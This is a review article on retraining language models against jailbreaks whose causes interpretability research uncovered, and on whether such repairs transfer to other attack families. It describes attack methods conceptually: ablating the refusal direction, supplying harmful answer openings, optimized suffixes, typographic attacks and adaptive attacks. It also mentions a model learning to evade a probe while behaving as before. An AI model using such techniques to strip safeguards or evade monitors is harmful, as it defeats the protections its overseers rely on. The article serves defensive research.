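# Safety training on attacks found through interpretability

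## How a discovered attack becomes training material

Safety training on attacks found through interpretability is a way of making language models harder to misuse. Interpretability is the study of what a neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does. This study is needed because developers design the procedure by which a network learns but do not specify what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. When researchers look inside a model and discover why a class of attacks succeeds, they can use the discovery to retrain the model. The retrained model may resist attacks in general, or it may resist only the kind that the researchers understood.

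### Teaching a model to refuse

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, until it follows instructions and declines harmful ones. The simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, uses pairs of a request and the answer the developers want. For a harmful request, the wanted answer is a refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the objective as a weighted sum:

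L = α × (loss on harmful requests paired with refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests paired with helpful answers)

The loss measures how unlikely the model is to produce the desired answer, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the refusals count toward the loss.

According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which relies here on earlier experiments by Bianchi and colleagues, a training mix with only about 5% refusal pairs is often enough to get safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts. Too much safety data makes the model refuse harmless requests that merely look risky. This is called over-refusal, and it is the usual side effect of safety training.

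Developers often add training on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the chat model learns to give answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization trains the chat model directly on the compared pairs, without the second model. *RISA* (2026) reviews these methods and others that replace some human judgments with written principles. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, applied three training methods to three open models and found that how a model computes a refusal depends on the training method as well as the data. So a weakness that researchers find in one model may be absent from another trained on the same examples with a different method.

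A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give harmful help it was trained to refuse. Jailbreaks that work in the same way form an attack family. Translating the request into another language is one family, and wrapping it in role-play is another. In a third, optimized suffixes, a search algorithm tunes a string of odd-looking text at the end of the request until the model complies. A model that resists one family may not resist another. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) describes models that refuse a complex optimized attack but answer the same request when it is translated or put in the past tense. The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer, as scored by a judge (usually another language model).

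### What researchers look at inside the model

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. In Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, every token (a word or a piece of one) has a list of 4,096 numbers at each of 36 layers. Each list is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Researchers search the activations for features, which are directions or units that correspond to a recognizable property of the input or output, such as "this text is in French".

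A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that finds features without anyone deciding in advance what to look for. It rewrites each list of activations h as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. An encoder turns h into feature strengths z, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activations as b + Dz, where the columns of D are the feature directions and b is a constant offset. Training penalizes both the rebuilding error and the number or size of the active features. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen team released autoencoders for Qwen3-8B with about 65,000 features per layer, of which only 50 or 100 are active at a time. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues warn that a feature can be useful for prediction or control without being part of the mechanism the model uses,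 and that an inactive feature does not prove that the information is absent.

A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier that reads one chosen property from the activations. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, used a logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, with learned weights, and converts it into a probability that the model will refuse. Trained on 256 examples, it was more than 95% accurate on validation data. Probes need almost no extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. However, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that they are fragile when the type of input changes, and that its methods did not fully solve this problem for jailbreaks. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests also flagged 29%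 to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful.

The refusal direction is the feature that matters most for this subject. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), who identified it in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran a model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average from the other:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

They did this for every layer and for several token positions, then kept the candidate that worked best on separate validation prompts. Dividing r by its length gives r̂, which keeps the direction and has length 1. Ablation removes a direction or component from the activations to see what depends on it:

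h' = h − r̂(r̂·h)

The product r̂·h measures how far the activations h extend along r̂, and the formula subtracts that amount. Suppose a toy model has two activations, which average (4, 1) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones. Then r = (3, 0) and r̂ = (1, 0), and ablation turns a request with activations (5, 2) into (0, 2). But even harmless requests average 1 along r̂, so 0 is an unnatural value for any input. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, therefore add the harmless average along r̂ back in when they ablate as an attack, which would give (1, 2) here.

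### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training means training a model to behave correctly on inputs chosen to make it fail. The usual formula comes from work on image classifiers by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In this formula, x is an input, y is the correct answer, and θ is the model's weights. The disturbance δ is whatever the attacker adds to the input, and S is the set of disturbances the attacker may use. L is the loss, which is high when the model gets the answer wrong. The inner "max" is the attack, which uses the disturbance in S that makes the loss highest. E averages this worst-case loss over all inputs, and the outer "min" is the training, which looks for the weights that make the average as small as possible.

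If the loss is small for every δ in S, no attack in S works, but this guarantee doesn't cover attacks outside S. For images, a natural choice of S is the set of changes too small for the eye to notice, but language has no such natural choice. *MixAT* (2025) keeps the formula for chat models and lists several possible sets: all rephrasings of a request, all strings one could append to it, or all small shifts in the numbers that encode its words. It also changes the loss to penalize the harmful answer, reward the refusal, and include a term that preserves ordinary usefulness.

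Choosing an attack family to train on means choosing S. The formula neither guarantees nor rules out protection against families outside S, so this has to be tested experimentally. A second gap, which Hu and colleagues stress, is that the average E should cover every request people might make, but real training averages over a finite dataset.

### Three ways to use a discovery

Once researchers have found an internal cause of a weakness, the most direct way to use it is to write prompts that trigger it and train on them. The Qwen team did a version of this, starting with existing safety data and listing the safety-relevant features that no example in it activated. For each missing feature, a language model wrote a plain request and several disguised variants. The target answer was a refusal for harmful requests and a helpful reply for harmless ones. The team kept an example only if it activated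 the feature it was written for, a check that ordinary data writing lacks. The resulting data covered 99.74% of the target features, while the same amount of safety data written without such targets left large gaps. Coverage is a weak measure because one example is enough to cover a feature, and it describes the training data rather than the trained model.

Researchers can also leave the prompts unchanged and disturb the activations in the way the attack does. Yu and colleagues had evidence that several attack families push activations away from the refusal direction, so they removed that direction from the activations on harmful requests, at random during training, and trained the model to refuse anyway. In the min-max formula, δ now changes the activations instead of the input text. This is a special case of latent adversarial training, which in its general form searches for a damaging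 disturbance and needs no interpretability finding. Casper (2024), in *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, compares the idea to safety factors in construction, where engineers may design a building for five times the load it should ever carry. Developers can't foresee every input, so they train against internal stresses greater than those known inputs produce. The analogy is limited because engineers know the direction of the load, whereas a disturbance along one internal direction is a good stand-in for unknown attacks only if those attacks use that direction.

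The third option is to use the internal signal to select the training data. Yin and colleagues studied reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. In the poorly defended ones, their probe detected a strong intention to refuse during the reasoning, which dropped suddenly just before the answer. They scored each example in a safety dataset of about 40,000 by the size of that drop and trained on the 700 with the largest drops. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate on the adversarial prompts of WildJailbreak, a public collection, fell from 38% to 6%. Training on the full dataset brought it to 1%. The paper calls the two results comparable, which overstates their similarity, but the smaller set used less than 2% of the data. The training data also came from WildJailbreak, so this test provides little evidence about unfamiliar families of attacks.

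Selection can also mean removing examples. *DataShield* (2026) addresses harmless-looking training data that weakens a model's safety. It measures how far each example would shift the model's activations along a "compliance direction" and discards the examples that would shift them most. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses a probe's score directly as the training signal. The model could learn to evade the probe while behaving as before, so the study also checks whether the unwanted property remains detectable after training.

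### An invented example with three families

Take a model and 100 harmful requests. Translation, role-play and optimized suffixes each succeed on 60 of them, and for simplicity these are the same 60 requests every time. The developers discover why translation works and train on it. Here are three models they might end up with, all numbers invented:

| | Before training | Narrow repair | Broad repair | General caution |
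|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (trained on) | 60% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| Role-play | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Optimized suffixes | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Average | 60% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| At least one attack succeeds | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Harmless requests refused | 3% | 3% | 3% | 30% |

The average is 40% for all three, so a developer who published only that number could claim the same success in each case. The average also depends on the mix of test prompts. If 80% of them were translations, the narrow repair would score 12% and look very effective.

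An attacker needs only one working attack, so the row for "at least one attack succeeds" counts a request as lost if any family gets through. This rate is still 60% after the narrow repair, so the repair has not helped against someone who tries all three families. The rate can never be lower than that of the most successful family, so a perfect defense against translation cannot hide a weakness to another family. It also depends on how much the families' successes overlap. If the three families succeeded independently of one another, the rate would start at about 94% and fall to 84% after the narrow repair and 78% after the broad one, making the difference between the repairs much less striking. The separate rate for each family should therefore appear next to the combined rate.

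The last column shows why over-refusal should be measured. That model matches the broad repair on every attack, but it does so by refusing more requests of every kind, including 30% of harmless ones, so it may have learned nothing about attacks. A fair comparison requires equal over-refusal, for instance by adjusting the weight α until the competing models refuse the same share of harmless requests before comparing them on the attacks.

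Real results are messier than the table. *MixAT* reports results for Zephyr-7B, a small open model with weak defenses, on 40 harmful requests. Training one version only on persuasive paraphrases cut the success rate of paraphrase attacks from 87.5% to 2.5%. The rate for optimized suffixes also fell, from 85% to 55%, so some protection carried over, but at least one attack still worked on 77.5% of the requests. When another version was trained on optimized suffixes, suffix attacks failed completely, but paraphrases still worked 65% of the time, and at least one attack again worked on 77.5% of the requests. The two models average about 22% and 21% over all seven kinds of test in that comparison. These averages make the models sound far safer than they are, since each model failed against at least one attack on 31 of the 40 requests.

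The two trained models differ sharply in over-refusal. On 250 harmless requests that sound risky, the original model complied with 98.8%, the paraphrase-trained model with 94%, and the suffix-trained model with 33.6%. The suffix-trained model also became much less vulnerable to several attack families outside its training, but it is hard to say how much of this is learned resistance and how much is refusal of nearly anything suspicious.

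### Held-out attacks and adaptive attacks

A held-out attack comes from a family absent from the training. In the invented example, role-play and suffixes are held out. Researchers usually run such tests with a fixed set of prompts that existed before the defense, which makes the tests easy to run and repeat. These attacks are held out only from the experiment's own training. The company that built the model may have trained it against role-play years earlier, and an outside researcher often cannot tell.

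In an adaptive attack, the attacker develops the attack against the defended model and revises it whenever it fails. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses this way, using automated search and human testers. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero. Other comparisons find smaller gaps in the same direction. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), a guard that nearly eliminated a fixed jailbreak failed in roughly one episode in three once the attacker adapted. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while doing a task for someone else. Averaged over several defenses on one small model, the best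 fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. The adaptive attacks ran on only 40 cases, picked because they were vulnerable, so the exact figures are less reliable than the direction of the difference.

The two kinds of test measure different things, and a model can pass one and fail the other. Success against held-out families is evidence that training on one weakness repaired something that other attacks also depend on. It does not show that the model is secure, because the prompts are fixed and are not adapted to get around the repair. Failure against an adaptive attacker shows that the model is insecure, but not why. The attacker may have switched to a family not covered in training or found a new variant of the one the developers trained on.

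## Case reports: weaknesses found by looking inside the network

The oldest evidence on this subject comes from case reports, in which researchers examine one network, find something inside it that explains why an attack works, and sometimes try to repair it. A good case report can establish that the finding was real and that the repair stopped the original attack. Few reports test the repaired model against a different family of attacks, which is the step that matters most here.

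### Features with two jobs in an image classifier

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) examined InceptionV1, which sorts photographs into classes such as "grey whale" and "fireboat". They ran a million photographs through the network and recorded one layer's activations at one random position in each. An algorithm arranged these activations on a flat map, with similar ones close together. They then divided the map into cells, averaged the activations in each cell, and generated a picture that would produce roughly that average. The resulting atlas shows what the layer responds to, from animal fur to printed text.

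They could also plot two similar classes against each other to see which features favored each class. This showed that some features responded to unrelated objects. One feature that counted toward "great white shark" responded to white teeth in a pink mouth, but also to the red stitching on a baseball. Another mainly supported "steam locomotive", but the network also used it to recognize scuba divers by their air tanks.

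This finding leads directly to an attack in which pasting a small picture of a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale makes the network classify it as a great white shark. Carter and colleagues tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 images, and about two in five images flipped to the intended class. Choosing the best corner and size for each image raised the rate to about one in two. They compared every patch with a patch of random noise to check that it did not work merely by covering up the animal. They acknowledge that an optimizer that searches for patches without using any understanding of the network finds far more reliable ones.

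Carter and colleagues tried no repair, so the case provides no evidence about other attack families. Their tool would also have been a poor way to check whether retraining had taught the network to distinguish teeth from stitching, because atlases of two slightly different models are hard to compare.

### Written labels on objects

CLIP is an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. It classifies a picture by comparing it with the names of the candidate classes and picking the closest name. Researchers at OpenAI examined individual neurons in its highest layers and found many that respond to an idea in whatever form it appears. One responds to pictures of spiders, the written word "spider", and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responds to piggy banks and a row of dollar signs.

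Writing can therefore have the same effect on CLIP as the object itself. Dollar signs on a photograph of a dog can make CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. Handwritten text often works too, so an attacker needs only pen and paper. Researchers call these typographic attacks.

The neurons explain the attack well, but it may not have been discovered through them alone. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) credit the idea to Alec Radford, who developed CLIP. Radford had noticed that the model was learning to read, and he suggested the attacks once it became clear that CLIP was using text to classify images.

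OpenAI's account describes no repair, but others have since tried several. In *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, Azuma and Matsui (2023) left CLIP unchanged and learned an extra token to put with each class name. They used no knowledge of the neurons. With the token at the beginning, accuracy rose from about 47% to 63% on real photographs of typographic attacks, and from 35% to 44% on synthetic ones. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by about one percentage point.

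Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, went back inside the model. They trained probes at every layer of several CLIP models, some to recognize the object in the picture and some to recognize the misleading word. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the layers. The jump came just after certain attention heads, which are components that move information from one part of the input to another. CLIP divides an image into patches and gathers its summary of the whole image in one extra position, the class token. For each head, the researchers measured how much of the class token's attention goes to writing:

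T = sum over images of (attention to patches with writing ÷ attention to all patches)

Hufe and colleagues ranked the heads by this score and tested them in order, setting each head's contribution to the class token to zero. They kept a head disabled only if this improved accuracy on attacked images, and they stopped before accuracy on ordinary images fell by a full percentage point. At most about 10% of the heads were disabled. Accuracy on ImageNet-100 pictures with misleading labels rose by up to 22 points without any training. They call this competitive with repairs that require training, so knowing the mechanism made the repair possible with less work but did not clearly make it more effective.

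Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, report larger gains, up to 46.9% across five CLIP models and four sets of attacks. They learned a separate dictionary of features for each head and looked at which images activate each feature. A low average similarity among those images suggests that the head responds to text, because images that activate a text feature often have nothing in common except the writing, while images that activate an object feature tend to look alike. One version of the repair suppresses such a head only when its output is unusually strong compared with its output on images without text, which brings the performance loss on ordinary images close to zero.

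These repairs carry over to new examples of the same attack. Hufe and colleagues chose the heads using synthetic labels on ImageNet-100 pictures, and the repair also worked on real photographs and on pictures of food and aircraft. But every attack in that comparison works through writing. There is little reason to expect the repair to stop other kinds of attack, since disabling the heads that read text should do nothing about a picture of a baseball. The repair also reduces the model's ability to read, and the small loss of accuracy at recognizing objects doesn't measure by how much. Hufe and colleagues recommend their "dyslexic" models for uses where the risk of manipulation outweighs the value of reading text.

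### Refusals that depend on the first few words

The best-known weakness found this way in language models is the refusal direction, but another has led to a simpler kind of training. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared chat models with their base models. They gave both the same harmful answers and measured how much the models' next-token predictions differed at each position. The differences were large over the first few tokens and small after that, so safety training had mainly changed how an answer begins. They also found that a base model with no safety training mostly goes on to refuse when given the first words of a refusal.

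This is interpretability only in a loose sense, because the comparison uses the models' output probabilities and not their activations. But it explains several attacks, since anything that gets the model past the opening of its answer should work. An attacker may be able to supply the opening directly, use an optimized suffix to make an agreeable opening more likely, or change the settings that control how the model picks its next token.

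The repair trains the model on recovery examples, each containing a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer, and then a refusal, so the model learns to refuse even after it has started a harmful answer. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, this training reduced the success rate of attacks that supply the first five tokens of the answer from about 42% to 3%. The success rate of optimized suffixes, which do not appear in the recovery examples, also fell, from about 37% to 18% on one set of requests and from about 66% to 19% on another.

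Among these cases, this is the best evidence that a repair can work against another family of attacks. But the two families are closely related, because the suffix search usually aims for an agreeable opening, which the recovery examples train the model to abandon. The result is much weaker evidence that the repair would work against translation and role-play, which may hide the harm in a request without relying on the opening. Even after the repair, the suffixes worked on nearly one request in five.

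### A refusal that disappears after the reasoning

Yin and colleagues found a sudden drop in the refusal signal in reasoning models. Here too, the outcome depends on a few tokens around the point where the answer begins. The researchers intervened on parts of the model and traced the drop to a small set of attention heads that work against refusal. They conclude that poorly defended reasoning models often recognize harmful requests correctly, but that something later suppresses the refusal.

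The finding mainly explains why existing attacks succeed, rather than leading to a new one. If the same few attention heads suppress refusal across different types of jailbreak, repairing them should help against many types; otherwise, the repair should help against only a few.

The published repair, training on the examples with the largest drops, does not show which is true, because the test prompts came from the same collection as those examples. A test that left one family out of the selection would have been more informative than the comparison with the full dataset.

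### Neurons whose effect reverses under attack

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroBreak*, built a visual tool for finding the neurons behind jailbreaks and gave it to security researchers who had not worked on it. These researchers studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 1,000 prompts from five kinds of attack. Half the prompts were for analysis and training, and half were for evaluation.

The tool first trains a probe at each layer to find a direction v for harmful content. It then selects neurons that matter when the model refuses a jailbreak, leaving out those that also matter for ordinary tasks. Two numbers describe each remaining neuron. Its "character" depends only on its output weights w:

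S = (w·v) / (|w| |v|)

Its "behavior" is what it actually contributes along the harmful direction on a particular prompt, given its activation m:

A = m × (w·v) / |v|

A neuron with a negative S normally pushes the model away from harmful content, but it pushes the model toward such content if m is negative. One expert compared successful jailbreaks with failed ones and found neurons that reversed in this way, which the expert called reversal neurons. Their A was negative when the jailbreak failed and positive when it succeeded.

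Giving these neurons and the ones that feed into them extra weight in fine-tuning improved the defense against all five attacks, but it also made the model refuse substantially more harmless requests. The expert then split the reversal neurons into those with a benign character and those with a harmful character. Emphasizing the benign group caused more over-refusal, so the final version favors the harmful group.

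That version gave the best overall results while changing only 0.2% of the model's parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model on the same data also produced low attack success rates, but it lowered a score for general ability from 0.61 to 0.58. LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on to the model, preserved general ability but left success rates of 16% and 14% for two of the attacks. These comparisons are better controls than most case reports have, because only the training method changes. However, the case studies used the evaluation prompts as well as the analysis prompts, so the winning strategy may have been shaped partly by the prompts later used to score it.

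The labels also need careful interpretation. Disabling the neurons labeled harmful in the last layer appeared to make the model safer, but disabling them in every layer made it less safe. Some of them apparently support neurons in later layers that produce refusals.

All five attacks were in the training data, so the study didn't test the repair on a held-out family, but one experiment gives a strong hint of what would happen. The expert disabled the safety neurons identified for one attack, AutoDAN, and measured the damage to the defenses against others. Defenses against two attacks fell much more than the defense against a third, TAP. AutoDAN and the first two all put a template in front of the harmful request, while TAP rewrites the request itself. A repair trained only on AutoDAN might therefore carry over to other template attacks and do much less against TAP. Zhang and colleagues had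 the data to test this, which would have been more useful than a sixth comparison on familiar attacks.

### Jailbreaks traced but not repaired

Two studies trace jailbreaks in finer detail, though neither trained a model on its findings. In *From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features*, Das, Chadha and colleagues (2026) examined Gemma-2-2B, a small open model with 26 layers, using sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 features per layer. They took 265 harmful prompts from 14 categories and identified the words in each prompt that expressed the harmful idea. They looked for groups of features that were active together on those words. To test whether a group affected harmfulness, they amplified its top features and had a language model score the resulting answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5.

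Amplification often made the answers more harmful, especially in layers 14 to 25. Starting from the single most harmful word worked about as well as starting from all of them. The stated baseline was the model's ordinary answer, so the comparison doesn't show how much harm would come from amplifying an arbitrary group of features just as strongly.

The result most relevant to training is that amplifying the same features had a much smaller effect on harmless rewrites of the prompts. The researchers conclude that the features are largely specific to the prompt. If so, training against one group of features might repair little beyond the prompts that revealed it. But the vulnerable layers were much the same across categories of harm, so training that acts on whole layers might reach further. The steering tests are not enough to determine which possibility is correct.

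Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, compared 30 harmless prompts with related attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each prompt, they drew a diagram of how features influence one another. Only four attacks succeeded. Of the four measures of change between diagrams they tried, one had a statistically significant correlation with success (r = 0.46, p = 0.01). It measures how much the influence along the strongest paths in the harmless diagram changes under attack.

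This result is fragile, given four successes and four measures. The signal came mostly from one family, in which the prompt moves from a harmless topic to a harmful request through a linking idea. When the researchers ran 500 more pairs with unrelated topics, the measure was exactly zero for every pair because the paired diagrams had almost nothing in common.

The researchers did try to repair the original model without training it. For each of the four successful attacks, they looked at the features missing from the harmless diagram and switched off the three that the attack had activated most strongly. The model still did not refuse in any of the four cases. The three features made up only about 15% of the new activation, so the attacks may have worked through many features at once. Alternatively, the researchers may have picked strong features that had little effect on the answer. According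 to the paper's abstract, targeted interventions "improve model robustness", but the experiments in the main text contradict this.

Both attackers and defenders can use a network's internal features. Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025) used them to construct jailbreaks in *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*.

### Side effects around a single repaired failure

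Even a repair that stops the intended jailbreak may damage the model's behavior on similar prompts. For *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected 400 failures in which a model had given usable harmful help, 50 for each of eight open models. They built a set of 29 related prompts around each failure. Nineteen kept the harmful intent but changed the wording, spelling, punctuation or language. Five had the same structure as the original but a harmless purpose, and five reused its alarming words in a harmless question.

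They then tested four methods that change activations while the model runs, without changing the weights. AST pushes activations toward refusal on every prompt, while CAST does so only when the activations match a chosen pattern. AdaSteer adjusts the push according to a signal of harmfulness, and AlphaSteer uses a learned push that should preserve useful behavior. Here are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent. The harmful column includes the original prompt, and MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

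| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbors not refused | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 31.2 | 97.1 | 68.28 |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7 | 73.8 | 65.78 |
| AdaSteer | 88.5 | 65.3 | 62.47 |
| AST | 88.4 | 47.8 | 62.09 |
| CAST | 81.5 | 70.8 | 68.21 |

With CAST, MMLU accuracy hardly changed, but the share of harmless neighbors that the model refused rose from about 3% to 29%. A developer who checked only general ability would have missed this damage. With AST, the model refused harmful prompts almost exactly as often as with AdaSteer, but it also refused more than half of the harmless neighbors.

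The kind of damage differed. With AlphaSteer, this model rarely refused because of alarming words, but it often refused harmless requests that had the same form as the harmful one, apparently because it treated that form as a sign of danger. Such damage isn't inevitable. On Qwen2.5-3B, AlphaSteer raised the refusal of harmful prompts from 40.1% to 92.5%, while the share of harmless neighbors answered without refusal fell only from 98.6% to 94.2%. However, MMLU accuracy fell by almost five points.

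The neighborhoods test a limited kind of transfer. Two of the nineteen harmful variants are translations, which count as a separate attack family, but the score averages them with misspellings and paraphrases, so a repair could fail on both translations and still score about 90%. These methods also change activations while the model runs, and training on the same failures could have different side effects. Still, the test is easy to apply to a trained model, and NeuroBreak's trouble with over-refusal suggests that training can cause similar damage.

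### Selected successes and missing controls

Case reports describe successful searches, so they don't show how many searches failed, although some researchers do mention failures. Carter and colleagues note that not every comparison of two classes yields a working patch. OpenAI's researchers looked for a San Francisco neuron in CLIP and did not find one, even though CLIP could often recognize photographs of the city. They suspect that the model stores the information in a more complicated form. The same kind of inspection could miss a weakness stored that way, leaving it out of the case reports.

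Repairs are also reported selectively. A researcher who finds a striking mechanism but fails to fix it has less reason to publish the failure or mention it in the abstract. To their credit, Wagle and colleagues reported in full that all four of their attempts failed, but someone who read only the abstract would have counted the paper as a success. The number of published successes is therefore a poor guide to how often such repairs work.

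Controls are the other difficulty. If developers train a model on examples of a weakness they found and then see fewer successful attacks from another family, finding that weakness may have helped, but any additional refusal training might have had the same effect. To tell which, they need a second model trained on the same number of examples from the same attack family, with the examples chosen without looking inside the network. Both models must also refuse harmless requests equally often. NeuroBreak comes close by training different parts of a model on the same data, but it doesn't test on an attack family left out of training.

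## Theory and early experiments: adversarial training and the attacks left out of it

Few case reports test a repaired model against a second family of attacks, but adversarial training researchers were running such tests on image classifiers by 2019. Although they did not start from anything found inside the network, their results still apply, because retraining a model on a discovered weakness is adversarial training with an unusual way of choosing the attacks. The systems in this section all predate 2025 and most are tiny by current standards, so the success rates are only of historical interest, but the reasoning about why protection does or doesn't extend to other attacks remains more relevant.

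The min-max formula can guarantee protection only against S, the set of disturbances used in training. If a test uses a different set T, the formula doesn't explain any protection against disturbances in T that lie outside S. Training can also fail to protect against disturbances in S, either because the attack used in training misses the worst ones or because no setting of the weights can withstand them all.

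### When one protection rules out another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, asked whether one classifier can resist several kinds of perturbation at once. L∞ noise can change every feature of an input, but each only by a small amount. L1 noise limits the total size of all changes, so an attacker can concentrate the whole change in a single feature.

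They studied an artificial task in which the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

x₀ = y with probability p₀, otherwise −y

x₁, …, x_d = independent normal draws with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d

If d = 10,000 and α = 3, then η = 0.03. L∞ noise of size 2η = 0.06 can't fool a classifier that looks only at x₀, because it is too small to change the sign of x₀. But an L1 budget of 2 is enough to turn +1 into −1. Another classifier could add up the weak features. When y is +1, their sum averages 300 with a standard deviation of 100, so this classifier is right about 99.9% of the time. The L1 attacker can only lower the average from 300 to 298, but the L∞ attacker can lower it to −300 by subtracting 0.06 from each of the 10,000 features.

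Tramèr and Boneh prove that every classifier, including any mixture of the two, has an error rate of at least 1/2 when averaged over the two attacks. Always answering +1 does as well. The reason is that the attacks can give examples with opposite labels the same distribution. In examples labeled +1, the L∞ attacker can subtract 0.06 from every weak feature. In examples labeled −1, the L1 attacker can reverse the sign of x₀. Both groups then have a strong feature that equals +1 with probability p₀ and weak features that average −0.03, so a classifier is right on one group only as often as it is wrong on the other. The same argument works with the labels swapped. Training would therefore fail here even if S included both kinds of noise, because no weights can bring the average error below 1/2.

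Tramèr and Boneh prove a nearly identical result for L∞ noise combined with small rotations and shifts of an image. They caution that real data are much more complicated than this task, so the proof does not show that such conflicts are inevitable. For jailbreaks, a conflict like this would arise only if the cue that reveals one family of attacks were one that another family could forge.

The conflict was milder on real images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, a network trained on L∞ noise classified 71.0% of the test images correctly under that noise, but only 16.4% when the attacker could choose between L∞ and L1 noise for each image. Training on whichever attack was stronger for each image raised the second figure to 61.1%. The most that could be expected was 66.2%, the accuracy of a separate network trained and tested on L1 noise alone. Training on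 both attacks fell about five points short of that ceiling, compared with about fifty for training on L∞ noise alone.

Results on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, were worse for a different reason. A network trained on three kinds of noise, L∞, L1 and L2 (which limits the root of the summed squares), reached only 52% accuracy. Most pixels in these images are black, and the network had learned to ignore any pixel below a certain brightness. L∞ noise cannot raise a black pixel above that threshold, but L1 and L2 noise can. The L1 and L2 attacks used in training follow the gradient, which indicates how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the loss. Below the threshold a tiny change has no effect, so the gradient is zero and these attacks could not tell which pixels to change. The network therefore appeared robust during training but failed against attacks that do not use gradients,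 a problem called gradient masking. All three kinds of noise were in S, but the search during training had missed the disturbances that broke the network.

Attackers can also mix types of attack. Tramèr and Boneh gave part of the attacker's allowance to a rotation and shift and the rest to L∞ noise, so neither was at full strength. A CIFAR-10 network trained on both attacks had 65.7% accuracy against the better of the two and 56.0% against the mixture. For an MNIST network, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing L∞ with L1 noise lowered accuracy much less, by about three points on CIFAR-10. Language models may have the same weakness, since an attacker can translate a role-play prompt, and training on translations and role-plays separately may not cover the combination.

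### Image attacks that nobody trained on

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 networks on photographs in 100 classes and attacked them in eight ways. Besides L∞, L2 and L1 noise, the attacks included elastic warping, noise added to the compressed JPEG form of an image, and artificial fog, snow and texture patterns that an optimizer tunes to cause mistakes. The score of a network against one attack is:

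score = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies at six attack strengths) ÷ (sum of the best accuracies reached by training on that attack)

A score of 100 means that the network does as well as if it had trained on the attack. Kang and colleagues averaged the scores over the six attacks other than L∞ and L2, and treated those six as unforeseen. Here is what happened as they raised the limit on L∞ noise during training:

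| Limit on L∞ noise in training | Score against L∞ noise | Average score against unforeseen attacks | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 7.3 | 14.0 | 86.7% |
| 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 | 83.9% |
| 8 | 82.6 | 42.2 | 79.8% |
| 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 | 74.5% |
| 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 | 70.8% |

Moderate training tripled the score against unforeseen attacks, so its benefits did transfer. Stronger training reversed part of this gain, even though the score against L∞ noise kept improving up to a limit of 16. This suggests that a bigger S is not always better, because every disturbance allowed at a limit of 4 is also allowed at 32.

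The strongest L2 training left ordinary accuracy even lower, at 68.3%, but that network still scored 50.5 against the unforeseen attacks, so the loss of ordinary accuracy does not explain the decline. Kang and colleagues suggest that heavy L∞ training fits the network to the peculiarities of L∞ noise and makes it worse at everything else. A developer who measured only L∞ robustness would have picked the network trained at a limit of 16, which does worse against new attacks than those trained at 4 or 8.

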